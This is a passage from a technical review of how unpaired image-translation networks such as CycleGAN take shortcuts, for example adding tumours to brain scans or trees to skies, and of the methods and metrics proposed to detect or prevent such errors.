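1. A known result on separating mixed signals shows that the sparsest mapping can differ from the intended one only by reordering the input pixels and applying a separate function to each.
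2. Matching the distributions leaves at most two smooth functions for each pixel. With D pixels, this makes at most D! × 2ᴰ candidates, a finite number.
3. Each wrong candidate agrees with the intended mapping only on a set of images with probability zero. A randomly drawn anchor therefore rules out all of them.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, that are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and the intended mapping doubles both. The proof leaves 2! × 2² = 8 candidates, one for each way of rotating or reflecting the unit square before doubling. These eight symmetries send the input (0.2, 0.7) to eight different points, so its correct output identifies the mapping. The input (0.3, 0.3) does not identify it, because swapping the two pixels leaves that input unchanged, but a random input falls on one of the square's lines of symmetry with probability zero.

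The theorem's assumptions exclude many of the tasks in earlier sections. The intended mapping must be invertible, and the mapping from aerial photographs to street maps is not. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, an exactly correct anchor, and inputs that fill a continuous region. MNIST images do not fill such a region, because some corner pixels are always black. If two pixels are both black in the anchor, the anchor cannot rule out a mapping that swaps them.

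Counting the non-zero entries of a large Jacobian during training would be too slow. Shrestha and colleagues instead nudge a random set of input pixels together and penalise the total change in the output:

L_sparse = E[ ‖(g(x + δz) − g(x))/δ‖₁ ]

Here z is zero except at the chosen pixels, and δ is a small number. Each estimate takes only two runs of the network. Instance normalisation links distant positions, which rules out a sparse Jacobian, so they also replaced it with normalisation over channels only.

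### How well one pair works

The first experiment used pairs of numbers in place of images. Without an anchor, the outputs covered the right region but in the wrong arrangement, with an error of 0.83. One anchor reduced the error to 0.17.

The two image tasks were translating MNIST digits into rotated digits and translating line drawings of shoes into photographs of shoes, also rotated by 90 degrees. The digit score is the root-mean-square error per pixel. The shoe score, LPIPS, compares two images using features from a trained network. Lower is better for both.

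| Method | Rotated digits | Rotated shoes |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| UNIT | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Labels for every image | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Sparsity and known pairs | 0.20 (one pair) | 0.32 (ten pairs) |

The comparison with CycleGAN on the digits is not entirely fair, because the new method used a network with two fully connected layers. Every input pixel in such a network can influence every output pixel, so it can easily represent a rotation. Testing the same network with parts of the method removed is more informative. Matching the distributions without sparsity or an anchor gave an error of 0.50, adding only the sparsity penalty gave 0.63, and adding only the anchor gave 0.65. The error fell to 0.20 only when both were present, as the theory predicts.

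The 0.20 figure also depends on how long the network trains. When the researchers tried five different anchors with 20,000 training steps instead of 50,000, the mean error was 0.367, close to the result with labels. They report pixel errors and sample images but not how many digits changed identity.

On the shoes, one pair gave a score of 0.400, no better than the existing methods StarGAN v2 (0.39) and ZeroDIM (0.38). Five pairs gave 0.379 and ten gave 0.320. Shrestha and colleagues blame imperfect sparsity and imperfect training. Another reason may be that a line drawing does not determine a shoe's colour, so the task lacks the single correct mapping that the theorem assumes. Even so, ten pairs take far less work than labelling every image.

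### Why CycleGAN often works anyway

If the losses permit so many wrong mappings, something else must explain why CycleGAN usually turns a horse into a zebra in the same pose.

Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) propose in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* that the intended mapping is usually the simplest one. They relate a mapping's complexity to the number of layers a network needs to compute it. For any two collections, a mapping needs some minimum complexity to bring its outputs close to the target distribution. They argue that few mappings of this minimum complexity do so, and that those few are likely to preserve the content of the image. A network that swaps 2s and 6s before rotating them has to recognise and redraw digits, so it should need more layers than one that only rotates them. A designer could therefore avoid the swap by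 choosing a network only just deep enough for the task.

The argument is plausible for digits but weaker elsewhere. In the number example, 2x and 2 − 2x both need a single layer, so they can't be distinguished by depth. Similarly, a network that swaps the labels for trees and buildings needs only a different choice of colours in its last layer, and CycleGAN made this mistake. A large network can also fail when the correct mapping is simple. No mapping is simpler than leaving the image unchanged, but the network that Moriakov and colleagues trained on MNIST permuted the digits. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim could reply that this network was much larger than the task required.

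AlAila, Jandaghi and colleagues (2024), in *On Unsupervised Image-to-image translation and GAN stability*, point to convolution instead. Because convolutional layers work locally, a network can learn to change colours and textures more easily than to compose a new picture. This would explain why CycleGAN handles colour and texture well but, as Zhu and colleagues found, has little success with changes of shape.

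In one MNIST task, the target images were digits with black and white reversed, and the network preserved each digit's identity while reversing its colours. In a second task, the target digits were also rotated by 15 degrees. The network produced rotated digits with reversed colours, but their identities were arbitrary. Networks that compress each image into a list of numbers with no spatial layout mostly reconstructed their inputs well, but they also matched digits arbitrarily.

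This evidence is thin. AlAila and colleagues show sample images without counting errors, and they do not report repeated runs. They used their own model, with one discriminator and generators of 480,000 parameters, compared with more than 11 million in CycleGAN. They also say their networks failed to train for a long time, until they corrected how the software handled gradients.

The rotation may be hard to learn because the required shift varies across the image, while a convolution applies the same weights everywhere. Distance alone may not explain the difficulty, since rotating a 28 by 28 image by 15 degrees moves the middle of each edge by less than four pixels, well within the reach of a few convolutional layers. One could test this by moving all the target digits four pixels to the right instead of rotating them. If the digits then kept their identities, distance would not be the problem.

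Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Generative Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, make a bolder claim. They argue that if both collections are the same, and the generator and discriminator are capable enough, the adversarial loss alone will make the network return its input. Their derivation starts with a loss that compares each image with its own output and ends with

E[ D(x) ] − E[ D(G(x)) ]

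They conclude that unpaired training pushes each G(x) towards its own x, but their final expression compares only averages. If x is uniform on [0, 1] and G(x) = 1 − x, the expression is zero for every D, although G returns the wrong number for every x except 1/2. The permuted MNIST digits also contradict the claim in practice.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues give stronger evidence for the role of the architecture than for that of the loss. On photographs of animal faces, the difference between input and output fell during training even though no loss measured it, and the outputs resembled the inputs apart from colours and backgrounds. In a second set of experiments, the generator passed each image through a 16 by 16 grid of features. Translated human faces kept the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, and animals changed mainly in colour. When they reduced the grid to 8 by 8, human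 faces changed sex and animals changed species. The animals kept their pose early in training but lost it as the images became more realistic. The adversarial loss was the same for both grids, so the closer match with the larger grid must have come from the generator.

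## Tumours and trees added to match the target images

In the digit experiments, both collections contained the same digits in roughly the same proportions, so the intended mapping was one of those that satisfied every loss. Real unpaired collections rarely match so well. Scans of one MRI type may come from a group with more tumours than scans of another, and street photographs from Germany show less open sky than a video game modelled on Los Angeles. The generator can then lower its adversarial loss by changing the content of its input, and the intended mapping no longer has the lowest loss.

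### How a mismatch forces changes

Suppose that a share p of the source images and a share q of the target images have some feature, such as a tumour. Let a be the share of all translated images that gain the feature and b the share that lose it. The outputs match the target collection only if

p + a − b = q

If q is larger than p, a must be at least q − p, and if q is smaller, b must be at least p − q. An exact match therefore changes at least |p − q| of the images. With p = 50 per cent and q = 80 per cent, at least 30 per cent of all images gain a tumour. Only the healthy half can gain one, so at least 60 per cent of the healthy images do.

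If a discriminator responds only to tumours and receives equal numbers of real and correctly translated images, its best score is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 for an image with a tumour and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29 for a healthy image. The generator therefore gets a higher score by adding a tumour to a healthy scan. With the best possible discriminator, the adversarial loss is −1.285 for the intended mapping and −1.386, its lowest possible value, for a generator that adds tumours to 60 per cent of the healthy scans. A stronger discriminator only increases the incentive to add tumours, and more images in the same proportions do not reduce it.

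The cycle-consistency loss does not prevent the first generator from adding tumours either. To match its own target collection, the second generator has to remove tumours from 37.5 per cent of the scans that have them. If it removes exactly the ones the first generator added, the round trip is perfect. It needs some trace in the image to tell added tumours from real ones, and a generator can leave such a trace, as CycleGAN did when it hid copies of aerial photographs in its output.

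The minimum of |p − q| applies to an exact match. Real training balances several losses and never matches the target perfectly, so a network may change fewer images. It may also change more, because additions and removals can cancel out.

### Tumours in translated brain scans

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested the effect by translating FLAIR brain scans into T1 scans. They used 1,700 slices from BRATS2013, a set of synthetic MRI scans in which every FLAIR slice has a matching T1 slice. Half the slices showed a tumour. They built their training sets from 1,400 slices and kept 300 for testing.

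They compared CycleGAN, a conditional GAN trained without an L1 term, and a network trained on the L1 loss alone. They trained 11 models of each, raising the share of images with tumours in the target collection from 0 to 100 per cent. CycleGAN's source collection stayed at 50 per cent. The other two methods need matched pairs, so their source and target shares rose together.

A small classifier then labelled each translated test scan as healthy or as showing a tumour. Its accuracy on the test set was 80 per cent. Cohen and colleagues also measured the average pixel difference between each translation and the true T1 scan.

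CycleGAN's outputs changed the most. The classifier labelled more of them as tumours when the target collection contained more tumours. A model trained with only healthy T1 scans removed tumours from the images, and one trained with only tumour scans added them.

The labels given to the conditional GAN's outputs varied less, but its pixel error changed with the share of tumours, and in the sample images the tumours became larger as the share rose. The L1 network was the least affected, failing clearly only when the training images contained no tumours and the test images did. After training only on tumour scans, it could still translate healthy ones, probably because a scan with a tumour also contains plenty of healthy tissue.

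The classifier is imprecise. If it makes errors equally often on both kinds of scan, and a share s of the outputs contains a tumour, it labels a share of 0.2 + 0.6s as tumour scans. That would be 20 per cent of the outputs when none contain a tumour and 56 per cent when 60 per cent do. The trend across the 11 models is therefore more informative than any single level. The classifier also misses changes in tumour size. Some tumour scans received the right label after translation by all 33 models, even though the tumour almost disappeared at one end of the range and grew at the other.

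The comparison between the losses is also uneven, because only CycleGAN's two training collections differed in their share of tumours. Paired training data include the correct T1 scan for each FLAIR scan, so the intended mapping minimises the conditional loss whatever the share of tumours. The conditional GAN's errors must therefore have another cause. Cohen and colleagues suggest that its discriminator uses more of its capacity for features that are common in training. Pix2pix adds a heavily weighted L1 loss, which would probably have reduced these errors.

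Cohen and colleagues call their most extreme models a "caricature", since nobody would knowingly translate a mixed group of patients with a model whose target images all show tumours. But these models make the cause clear, because CycleGAN's source images stayed the same while its target images changed, and the tumours in the output changed with them. The experiment does not show how often a hospital system would add or remove a tumour, because the scans were synthetic, each setting had a single model, and no radiologist judged the results. Milder mismatches are also harder to detect. If 50 per cent of the source images and 55 per cent of the target images showed tumours, matching the target share exactly would mean adding tumours to 10 per cent of the healthy scans. That change would be serious for patients but hard to detect with a classifier that is 80 per cent accurate.

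Unequal collections are normal in this field. *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 publications on adversarial training in cancer imaging and lists the imbalance between healthy and sick subjects among the field's particular difficulties. CycleGAN is also still used there. *Revolutionizing Brain Tumor Imaging* (2025) trains a three-dimensional version to predict maps of water diffusion in the brain from T1 scans, with 1,000 healthy people in its training data. Designers can balance the two collections for tumours if they know which scans have them, but they can't do so for a condition that nobody has labelled. Cohen and colleagues stress that unknown features can shift in the same way.

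For this reason, they advise against letting doctors interpret translated scans without tools to verify the translation, but they do not object to using such scans to train other networks. *GAN-based synthetic FDG PET images from T1 brain MRI* (2025) uses synthetic scans in a similar way. It trains a detector of epilepsy lesions on the MRI scans of 35 healthy people, paired with PET scans generated by a GAN. The best such detector found 74 per cent of the lesions. The detector learns what a normal brain looks like, so a generator biased towards healthy PET scans does less harm here than it would if a radiologist were reading its output.

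### Missing and invented features in virtual staining

In virtual staining, a network predicts how tissue would look with a chemical stain that hasn't been applied. Recent studies document networks both adding and omitting tissue features.

ERG is a marker of the cells that line blood vessels. In *Deep learning-enabled virtual multiplexed immunostaining of label-free tissue for vascular invasion assessment* (2025), pathologists found the virtual ERG stain comparable to the real one overall, and occasionally better because it had less background colour. But one pathologist examined three cases closely and found that in case 19 the virtual stain marked only occasional cells where the real stain marked multiple. The stain is meant to help find tumours that have invaded blood vessels, so missing vessel cells could affect the diagnosis.

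*On the Utility of Virtual Staining for Downstream Applications* (2025) gives an example of an invented feature. Two networks predicted a fluorescent marker, Lamin A/C, from images of unstained cells. Their outputs scored 0.84 and 0.87 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. But at one dividing cell, the virtual stain showed a bright glare that was absent from the real fluorescence image. SSIM is averaged over all the pixels, so an error at one cell barely changes the score.

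Neither case has been shown to be a shortcut. The second paper traces the glare to brightness variations in the input image, not to a difference between collections. The ERG-positive cells might be missing because the training data contained too few of them, or equally because their signal in the unstained tissue is weak. Retraining the network with different shares of ERG-positive cells, as Cohen and colleagues did with tumours, would help distinguish these explanations.

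Other researchers are working on detecting the errors. *Pathology-Guided Virtual Staining Metric for Evaluation and Training* (2025) argues that the usual similarity scores measure texture and often fail to reflect diagnostic quality. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (2024) presents AQuA, an automatic check for hallucinations, which are features that a network has made up. The paper reports that AQuA also detects kinds of hallucination it was not trained on.

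### Trees in the sky and stamped hood ornaments

Errors of this kind are much easier to see in street scenes. Researchers often translate frames from Grand Theft Auto V to resemble Cityscapes, a collection of daytime photographs taken from a car in 50 German cities. The game supplies a correct label for every pixel at no cost, and realistic frames with those labels would be useful for training driving systems. The labels become wrong if the translation changes what is in the picture. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) studies this fault, called semantic flipping, in which one kind of content turns into another.

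Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021), in *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement*, mapped where each kind of object tends to appear in the two collections. The top of the picture shows sky much more often in the game and trees much more often in Cityscapes. A discriminator can therefore give a higher score to any image with leafy texture at the top, and the generator then lowers its loss by drawing trees in the sky. So the shares p and q matter at each position, not only for the whole picture. Two collections with equal amounts of sky and trees could still cause flipping if the trees were in different places.

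Cityscapes photographs also show the hood of the car that carried the camera, including its star logo. Several translation networks added this star to the bottom of game frames. Among the methods Richter and colleagues compared, CUT and CyCADA produced the star logo, while MUNIT produced trees in the sky. Theiss, Leverett and colleagues (2022) call the stars "Mercedes hood ornaments" in *Unpaired Image Translation via Vector Symbolic Architectures*.

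The stars that CyCADA adds are surprising because its training includes a loss meant to preserve content. This loss penalises translations that change the labels a segmentation network assigns to each pixel. Richter and colleagues point out that this network was trained only on unmodified game frames, so it may have become unreliable as translation changed the frames.

A star in a fixed place resembles the stock window boxes in CycleGAN's label maps. However, pixels at the edges of a window influence the box, whereas a network could draw the star on every frame without using the input. In the linear interpreter, such a star would appear in the residual r and not in F.

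Jia and colleagues provide further evidence that the mismatch causes the flipping. They divided Cityscapes into two groups with different content, then trained CUT to turn label maps from one group into photographs like those in the other. When they made the two sides more alike by adding images from the opposite groups, the network flipped less. They judged this by eye, but it is the result we would expect from the arithmetic.

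Trees in the sky are shortcuts because they lower the loss but are wrong on ordinary frames of the game. Whether other changes count as shortcuts depends on what the designers want. Richter and colleagues say their network turns dry hills green, and present this as an improvement that imitates the German climate. Theiss and colleagues criticise the same network for covering a sandy slope with grass. The grass is correct if the aim is to make Los Angeles itself look German, but the sand should stay if the aim is to make the city look as if a German camera had filmed it.

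### Comparing patches with similar content

Richter and colleagues had the discriminator compare patches covering about 7 per cent of the image, whereas earlier methods typically used 30 to 50 per cent. The smaller patches leave less of the overall layout to exploit.

They also paired the patches by content. A trained image-recognition network turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, φ. A game patch i and a real patch j count as a match if

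φᵢ · φⱼ / (‖φᵢ‖ ‖φⱼ‖) > 0.5

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. During training, the discriminator receives matching patches from the two collections. Suppose half of all game patches show sky but only a fifth of the real ones do. If every game patch is paired with a similar real patch, half of the patches in both samples show sky, so the discriminator can no longer use the amount of sky to tell the two collections apart.

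Their network has other safeguards, including a loss that penalises large structural differences between input and output. The generator also receives G-buffers, intermediate images of depth, materials and lighting that a game engine computes while drawing a frame. A separate segmentation network supplies label maps to the discriminator, which can then judge whether a patch of road looks like real road.

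To measure the effect, Richter and colleagues compared features of the translated frames with those of Cityscapes photographs, using only patches with similar label maps. Lower distances are better. At one of the deeper feature levels, reducing the width of unmatched patches from 400 to 196 pixels lowered the distance from 9.50 to 4.30, and matching lowered it further to 3.61. Most of the improvement thus came from the smaller patches. The larger patches also produced more trees and stars.

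The method still does poorly on things that Cityscapes lacks. Theiss and colleagues found that it tended to remove palm trees from the game frames. In the notation above, q is zero for palm trees, so an exact match would remove them all.

### Treating similar inputs alike

SRUNIT, the method of Jia and colleagues, needs neither G-buffers nor labels. It builds on CUT, which trains the features of each output patch to resemble those of the input patch at the same position more than those of other input patches. Jia and colleagues argue that the features CUT learns are not accurate enough to prevent flipping. They add a loss that discourages small changes in the input from altering the content of the output:

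L_robust = E[ ‖h(x) − h(G_τ(x))‖ / ‖τ‖ ]

Here h extracts the features, and G_τ(x) is the output after adding a small random disturbance τ to the network's internal representation of x. The loss is averaged over several layers.

The tumour example helps explain why this might work. To match a target share of 80 per cent, the generator has to add tumours to 60 per cent of the healthy scans, which is difficult if it must treat similar scans alike. If it can only change all of the healthy scans or none of them, the adversarial loss is −1.285 for changing none and −1.237 for changing all, so the generator does better with the intended mapping, which changes none. With a target share of 90 per cent, the losses are −1.183 and −1.314, so it does better by adding a tumour to every healthy scan. Consistency can therefore prevent flipping when the mismatch is moderate but encourage it when the mismatch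 is large.

Jia and colleagues tested translations much as Isola and colleagues did, with a segmentation network trained on real Cityscapes photographs. They report the share of pixels labelled correctly and the mean intersection over union (mIoU). A category's intersection over union is the number of pixels with that label in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number with it in either. The mIoU is the average over all categories.

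On the Cityscapes task with deliberately mismatched groups, SRUNIT raised CUT's mIoU from 23.4 to 27.2 per cent. Directly penalising the difference between input and output features gave 23.2, no better than CUT alone. On game frames, SRUNIT's gain over CUT was smaller, from 20.4 to 22.7, and the ordinary CycleGAN scored higher than both, at 23.8. But SRUNIT had the highest pixel accuracy in that comparison.

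### Reversing the translation with long vectors

Theiss and colleagues designed VSAIT, which represents each image patch as a vector of 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1. In this system, called a vector symbolic architecture, multiplying two vectors entry by entry links what they represent, such as a colour and an object. Random vectors of this length are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the vectors for unrelated content, such as sky and trees, should have a similarity close to zero.

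A made-up example with four numbers shows the idea:

| Meaning | Vector |
|---|---|
| Sky | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| Trees | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Look of the game | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Look of Cityscapes | (1, −1, 1, 1) |

Multiplying sky by the look of the game gives game sky, (1, −1, −1, −1). Multiplying the two looks together gives a converter, u = (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying game sky by u gives (1, 1, −1, 1), which is Cityscapes sky. Multiplying by u again returns game sky, because each entry of u is 1 or −1 and so squares to 1.

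Now suppose that the generator turns the sky into trees. Cityscapes trees are (1, −1, 1, 1), and u converts them to (1, 1, 1, −1). The product with game sky is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the result has nothing in common with the original patch. VSAIT penalises exactly this lack of similarity:

L_VSA = E[ 1 − cos(v_x, u ⊗ v_G(x)) ]

The vectors v_x and v_G(x) represent the same patch before and after translation, and ⊗ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The real system computes the patch vectors from the features of a trained image-recognition network, and another network learns a converter u for each patch. The system isn't given the vectors for sky or for the look of the game.

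The learned converter weakens the guarantee, because if the generator turned every patch of sky into trees, the converter could in principle learn to turn trees back into sky, and the loss would be low. As with SRUNIT, consistent flipping is harder to rule out than flipping that affects only some patches.

The experiments are more persuasive than the geometry. On game frames, mIoU was 30.9 per cent for the full system, 17.5 with a random converter and 10.2 without the new loss. Reducing the weight of that loss from 10 to 1 lowered mIoU to 21.6 and brought the flipping back.

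Theiss and colleagues also made two collections from street maps and aerial photographs, with different amounts of land and water. Every test image has a correct translation to compare with the output. When turning maps into photographs, VSAIT brought 69.3 per cent of pixels within 50 brightness levels of the true photograph, compared with 45.9 per cent for SRUNIT. In the other direction, with a stricter limit of 5 levels, VSAIT scored slightly lower than SRUNIT (32.1 against 32.8 per cent). Theiss and colleagues suspect that their patch vectors represent the flat areas of a map poorly.

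### Why a better distribution score can accompany worse content

Many papers evaluate translations with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). A trained recognition network extracts features from the translated images and the target photographs, and KID measures how far apart the two sets of features are. Lower values are supposed to mean more realistic images.

KID has the same weakness as the adversarial loss. In the simplest version of such a distance, the only feature is the presence of a tumour, and the distance is the squared difference between the shares of output and target scans that contain one. The intended mapping scores (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, while the mapping that adds tumours to 60 per cent of the healthy scans scores zero. More generally, Richter and colleagues point out that a network could minimise KID by ignoring its input and reproducing real target photographs. If the network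 preserves the content of the game, KID should not fall below a certain value.

One method in their results only adjusts colours, so it cannot add trees. It barely changed KID (multiplied by 1,000), which was 41.4 for the original game frames and 41.3 after the adjustment. But it reduced the distance from 56.9 to 21.7 on the measure that compares only patches with similar content. Most of that improvement did not show up in KID because the scenes themselves still differed.

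The next table gives scores for translating the game into Cityscapes. The segmentation scores are from Jia and colleagues, except VSAIT's. KID is again multiplied by 1,000. Theiss and colleagues took the KID values for CUT and for Richter and colleagues' method from the Richter paper. GcGAN requires the output to rotate or flip when the input does, and DRIT tries to separate content from style.

| Method | Correct pixels | mIoU | KID |
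|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 66.3% | 23.8% | – |
| GcGAN | 65.6% | 22.6% | 12.3 |
| DRIT | 64.3% | 21.0% | 14.7 |
| CUT | 64.6% | 20.4% | 21.2 |
| SRUNIT | 67.2% | 22.7% | 16.3 |
| Richter and colleagues | – | – | 11.0 |
| VSAIT | 76.5% | 30.9% | 8.7 |

DRIT has a better KID than SRUNIT but worse segmentation scores, which would be expected if some of its apparent realism came from adding trees to the sky. VSAIT is best on both measures. This is possible because realistic colours and textures improve KID even when the content stays the same.

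The segmentation scores do not measure only content either, because a network trained on real photographs may mislabel a correct building whose texture looks artificial. VSAIT's lead is also less certain than it looks, because the two groups probably tested on different frames. Theiss and colleagues trained on 20,000 game frames, while Jia and colleagues trained on all but 500 of nearly 25,000.

Scores disagree in a similar way in virtual staining. *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints* (2026) compares methods that predict antibody stains from an ordinary tissue stain. One method, TDKStain, had less than half the KID of another, PyramidPix2Pix (0.030 against 0.068), but its images were no closer to the real stain overall. TDKStain did slightly better on SSIM (0.347 against 0.339) but worse on DISTS, a perceptual distance from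 the real stained image (0.295 against 0.255), and on a measure of the total amount of stain.

One way to avoid the problem is to train a segmentation network on the translated frames with their original labels, then test it on real photographs. If the sky has turned into trees, the network learns from wrong labels and should do worse. Pasios and Nikolaidis (2025), in *CARLA2Real*, did this with frames from the driving simulator CARLA, using VSAIT and a smaller version of the network designed by Richter and colleagues. The table gives the resulting mIoU on Cityscapes for two of the simulator's towns:

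| Training frames | Newer, detailed town | Older, simpler town |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 16.5% | 14.7% |
| Translated with VSAIT | 26.9% | 27.5% |
| Translated with the Richter network | 30.2% | 31.9% |
| Real Cityscapes photographs | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Both translations helped a great deal. The Richter network did better, but it had the advantage of the G-buffers and was part of the tool that Pasios and Nikolaidis were presenting. Their version kept the palm trees. They also included simulator views with the car's hood in the training data, which reduces the mismatch in that part of the picture before training begins.

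## Outputs that are always the same, or always the input

With the faults described so far, most of the output still depends on the input. In more extreme cases, a network can give every input the same output or return every input unchanged. Training can fail to correct a constant output when the losses do not compare the output with the input. Copying can achieve a low loss when the input would already pass as a good output.

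### The same photograph for every label map

In their comparison of losses for pix2pix, Isola and colleagues got nearly the same street photograph for every label map when the discriminator did not receive the input. Besides the share of correct pixels, they report two measures that give rare categories as much weight as common ones:

| Training loss | Correct pixels | Accuracy averaged over categories | Mean intersection over union |
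|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, discriminator without the input | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| L1 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial, discriminator with the input | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| L1 and adversarial without the input | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| L1 and adversarial with the input | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Real photographs | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The street scenes come from Cityscapes, which is normally scored on 19 categories. Giving every pixel the same label would therefore yield an average accuracy of about 0.05, and the constant photograph did no better.

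A small example shows the effect of giving the discriminator the input. Suppose there are only two label maps, A and B, which are equally common and whose correct photographs are a and b. The table gives the adversarial loss for three rules, each against the best possible discriminator. The generator is trained to lower this loss.

| Rule | Output for A | Output for B | Loss without the input | Loss with the input |
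|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | a | b | −1.386 | −1.386 |
| Swapped | b | a | −1.386 | 0 |
| Constant | a | a | −0.955 | −0.693 |

A discriminator that isn't given the input cannot distinguish the swapped rule from the correct one. But the constant rule has a higher loss than either, because a perfect discriminator would detect that b never appears among the generated photographs. The constant output must therefore result from how training proceeds, since it does not minimize the loss.

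Suppose the correct outputs for label maps A and B are a and b, but the generator produces a for both. The best discriminator that receives only the output scores a at 1/3 and b at 1, so the generator can quickly improve its loss by producing b for both. The discriminator's scores then reverse, and the generator can go back to a. Researchers call this kind of failure "mode collapse". If the discriminator also receives the label map, it scores the pair (A, a) at 1/2, (B, a) at 0 and (B, b) at 1, so the generator improves by changing its incorrect output for B.

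Producing the same photograph for every input is closer to a training failure than to a shortcut as defined here, because it does not satisfy even the weaker loss. The swapped rule would be a shortcut.

The L1 loss also prevents a constant output, and with it in place, adding the input to the discriminator raises the three scores by only 0.02 or 0.03. People mistook the blurred aerial photographs produced with L1 alone for real ones in 0.8 per cent of trials, compared with 18.9 per cent when Isola and colleagues added the conditional adversarial loss. For turning street photographs into label maps, L1 alone was the most accurate. It labelled 0.86 of pixels correctly, against 0.83 with both losses. The conditional adversarial loss alone scored 0.74 and added many small objects that were not in the scene.

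Even the full system gives nearly the same output each time it receives the same input. Isola and colleagues wanted variety, since many photographs can fit one label map, so they fed the generator random noise along with the label map, but it learned to ignore the noise. They then used dropout, which switches off random units, and kept it on after training, but the outputs still varied only slightly. This is unsurprising, because each label map in the training data is paired with a single photograph.

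### Comparing a network with stock shapes

A network might also classify its input and return a typical output for that class. This is harder to notice than a constant output because the result changes with the input. Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, tested for this in networks that predict an object's three-dimensional shape from one picture. The same test could also be applied to image-to-image translation networks.

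They chose three leading networks. AtlasNet assembles a shape from small patches of surface, OGN builds it from cubes of different sizes, and Matryoshka Networks combine nested depth maps. All three trained on ShapeNet, a collection of computer models of objects in 55 categories. The researchers then built methods that can only give stock answers:

- **Clustering.** They sorted the training shapes into 500 groups and averaged each group into a single shape. A classifier assigns a new picture to one of the groups and returns its average shape.
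- **Retrieval.** A network predicts a list of 512 numbers that describes the object's shape, and the method returns the training shape with the closest description.
- **Oracle.** For each test object, the method looks up the correct answer and returns the training shape most similar to it. Nobody could use this in practice, but it sets an upper limit for retrieval.

The score was intersection over union, measured on the volumes of the two shapes. Retrieval had a higher mean and median than all three networks and was the best method in 30 of the 55 categories. Clustering beat AtlasNet and OGN. The oracle scored far higher than every other method, so most test objects had a close match in the training set. More training shapes in a category did not lead to better scores.

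Tatarchenko and colleagues also compared the spread of scores within each category. For the vast majority of categories, they found no statistically significant difference between the networks and the stock-answer methods. They concluded that the networks "do not actually perform reconstruction but image classification".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose one method scores 0.4 on one chair and 0.6 on another, while a second method scores 0.6 and 0.4. The two methods have the same distribution of scores, even though their outputs differ for both chairs. Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence of similarity, especially in a category with few test objects. The results do show that a network could reach these scores on ShapeNet without reconstructing anything.

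The comparison can serve as a general test for template solutions. If the network does no better than retrieval, stock answers are enough for that benchmark, and only a further test can show whether the network relies on them. If it scores between retrieval and the oracle, a better retrieval method might still match it. If it beats the oracle, it must be producing outputs that are not in the training set.

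For building fronts, the retrieval method would find the most similar training photograph and return its label map unchanged. Without its cycle-consistency loss, CycleGAN gave every street photograph the same label map, which is in effect an even simpler baseline. A network that puts stock windows in the right places could still beat the oracle, because the complete label map would be new. The test detects whole stock outputs but would miss the kind of template creation that Navarrete Michelini and colleagues describe.

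### Why stock shapes did so well

All the shapes in a ShapeNet category face the same way, so a network can return a typical car, for example, without working out the camera angle. When Tatarchenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with each shape turned to match the picture, OGN and Matryoshka Networks lost a little accuracy and retrieval lost more. Part of retrieval's loss came from having far more shapes to tell apart, since each object now counted as a separate shape for every view.

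The comparison also depends on how accuracy is measured. Half of the retrieval method's answers scored below 0.43, and even two shapes that score 0.59 can be visibly different, because much of a solid object's volume lies inside it, where surface detail makes no difference. Tatarchenko and colleagues recommend comparing points on the two surfaces instead, and counting a point as correct if its distance from the other surface is within 1 per cent of the width of the reconstructed space. By that measure, with the shapes turned to match the picture, retrieval was no longer clearly ahead, and every method reconstructed few objects accurately.

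The researchers call recognition a "shortcut solution". The label fits if the designers want the shape of the particular object in the picture but the network returns a similar object with the wrong legs or handles. The researchers did not test this directly. One test would be to remove an armrest from a picture of a chair and check whether it also disappears from the predicted shape.

*Few-Shot Generalization for Single-Image 3D Reconstruction via Priors* (2019) took the finding to mean that the networks memorise training shapes and retrieve similar ones, which it calls a sign of overfitting. But stock answers did comparatively well on new objects, so this behaviour is closer to what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut than to what they call overfitting.

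*Detail Preserved Point Cloud Completion via Separated Feature Aggregation* (2020) compares a retrieval baseline with two earlier networks at filling in the missing parts of an object recorded as a cloud of points. Retrieval did much worse, with an average F-score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.44, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the networks. The networks were evidently doing more than this retrieval method could. This is little evidence about networks that work from a picture, though, because an incomplete scan already gives the exact position of part of the object.

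Other researchers tested networks on categories absent from training, where a network cannot return a training shape of the right category. *On the generalization of learning-based 3D reconstruction* (2020) includes such tests and also reports that a shared orientation makes the task simpler. *Novel Object Viewpoint Estimation through Reconstruction Alignment* (2020) reports that its network can predict the outline or depth of unfamiliar objects from a new angle. It suggests that the network memorises less because its design forces it to represent the input in three dimensions and because the training objects have no shared orientation. *Single-view 3D Mesh Reconstruction for Seen and Unseen Categories* (2022) also targets both categories in the training set and categories outside it. Testing on unseen categories does not fully rule out memorisation, since a memorised sofa might be a passable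 answer for an unfamiliar bench.

### A generator that copies everything or nothing

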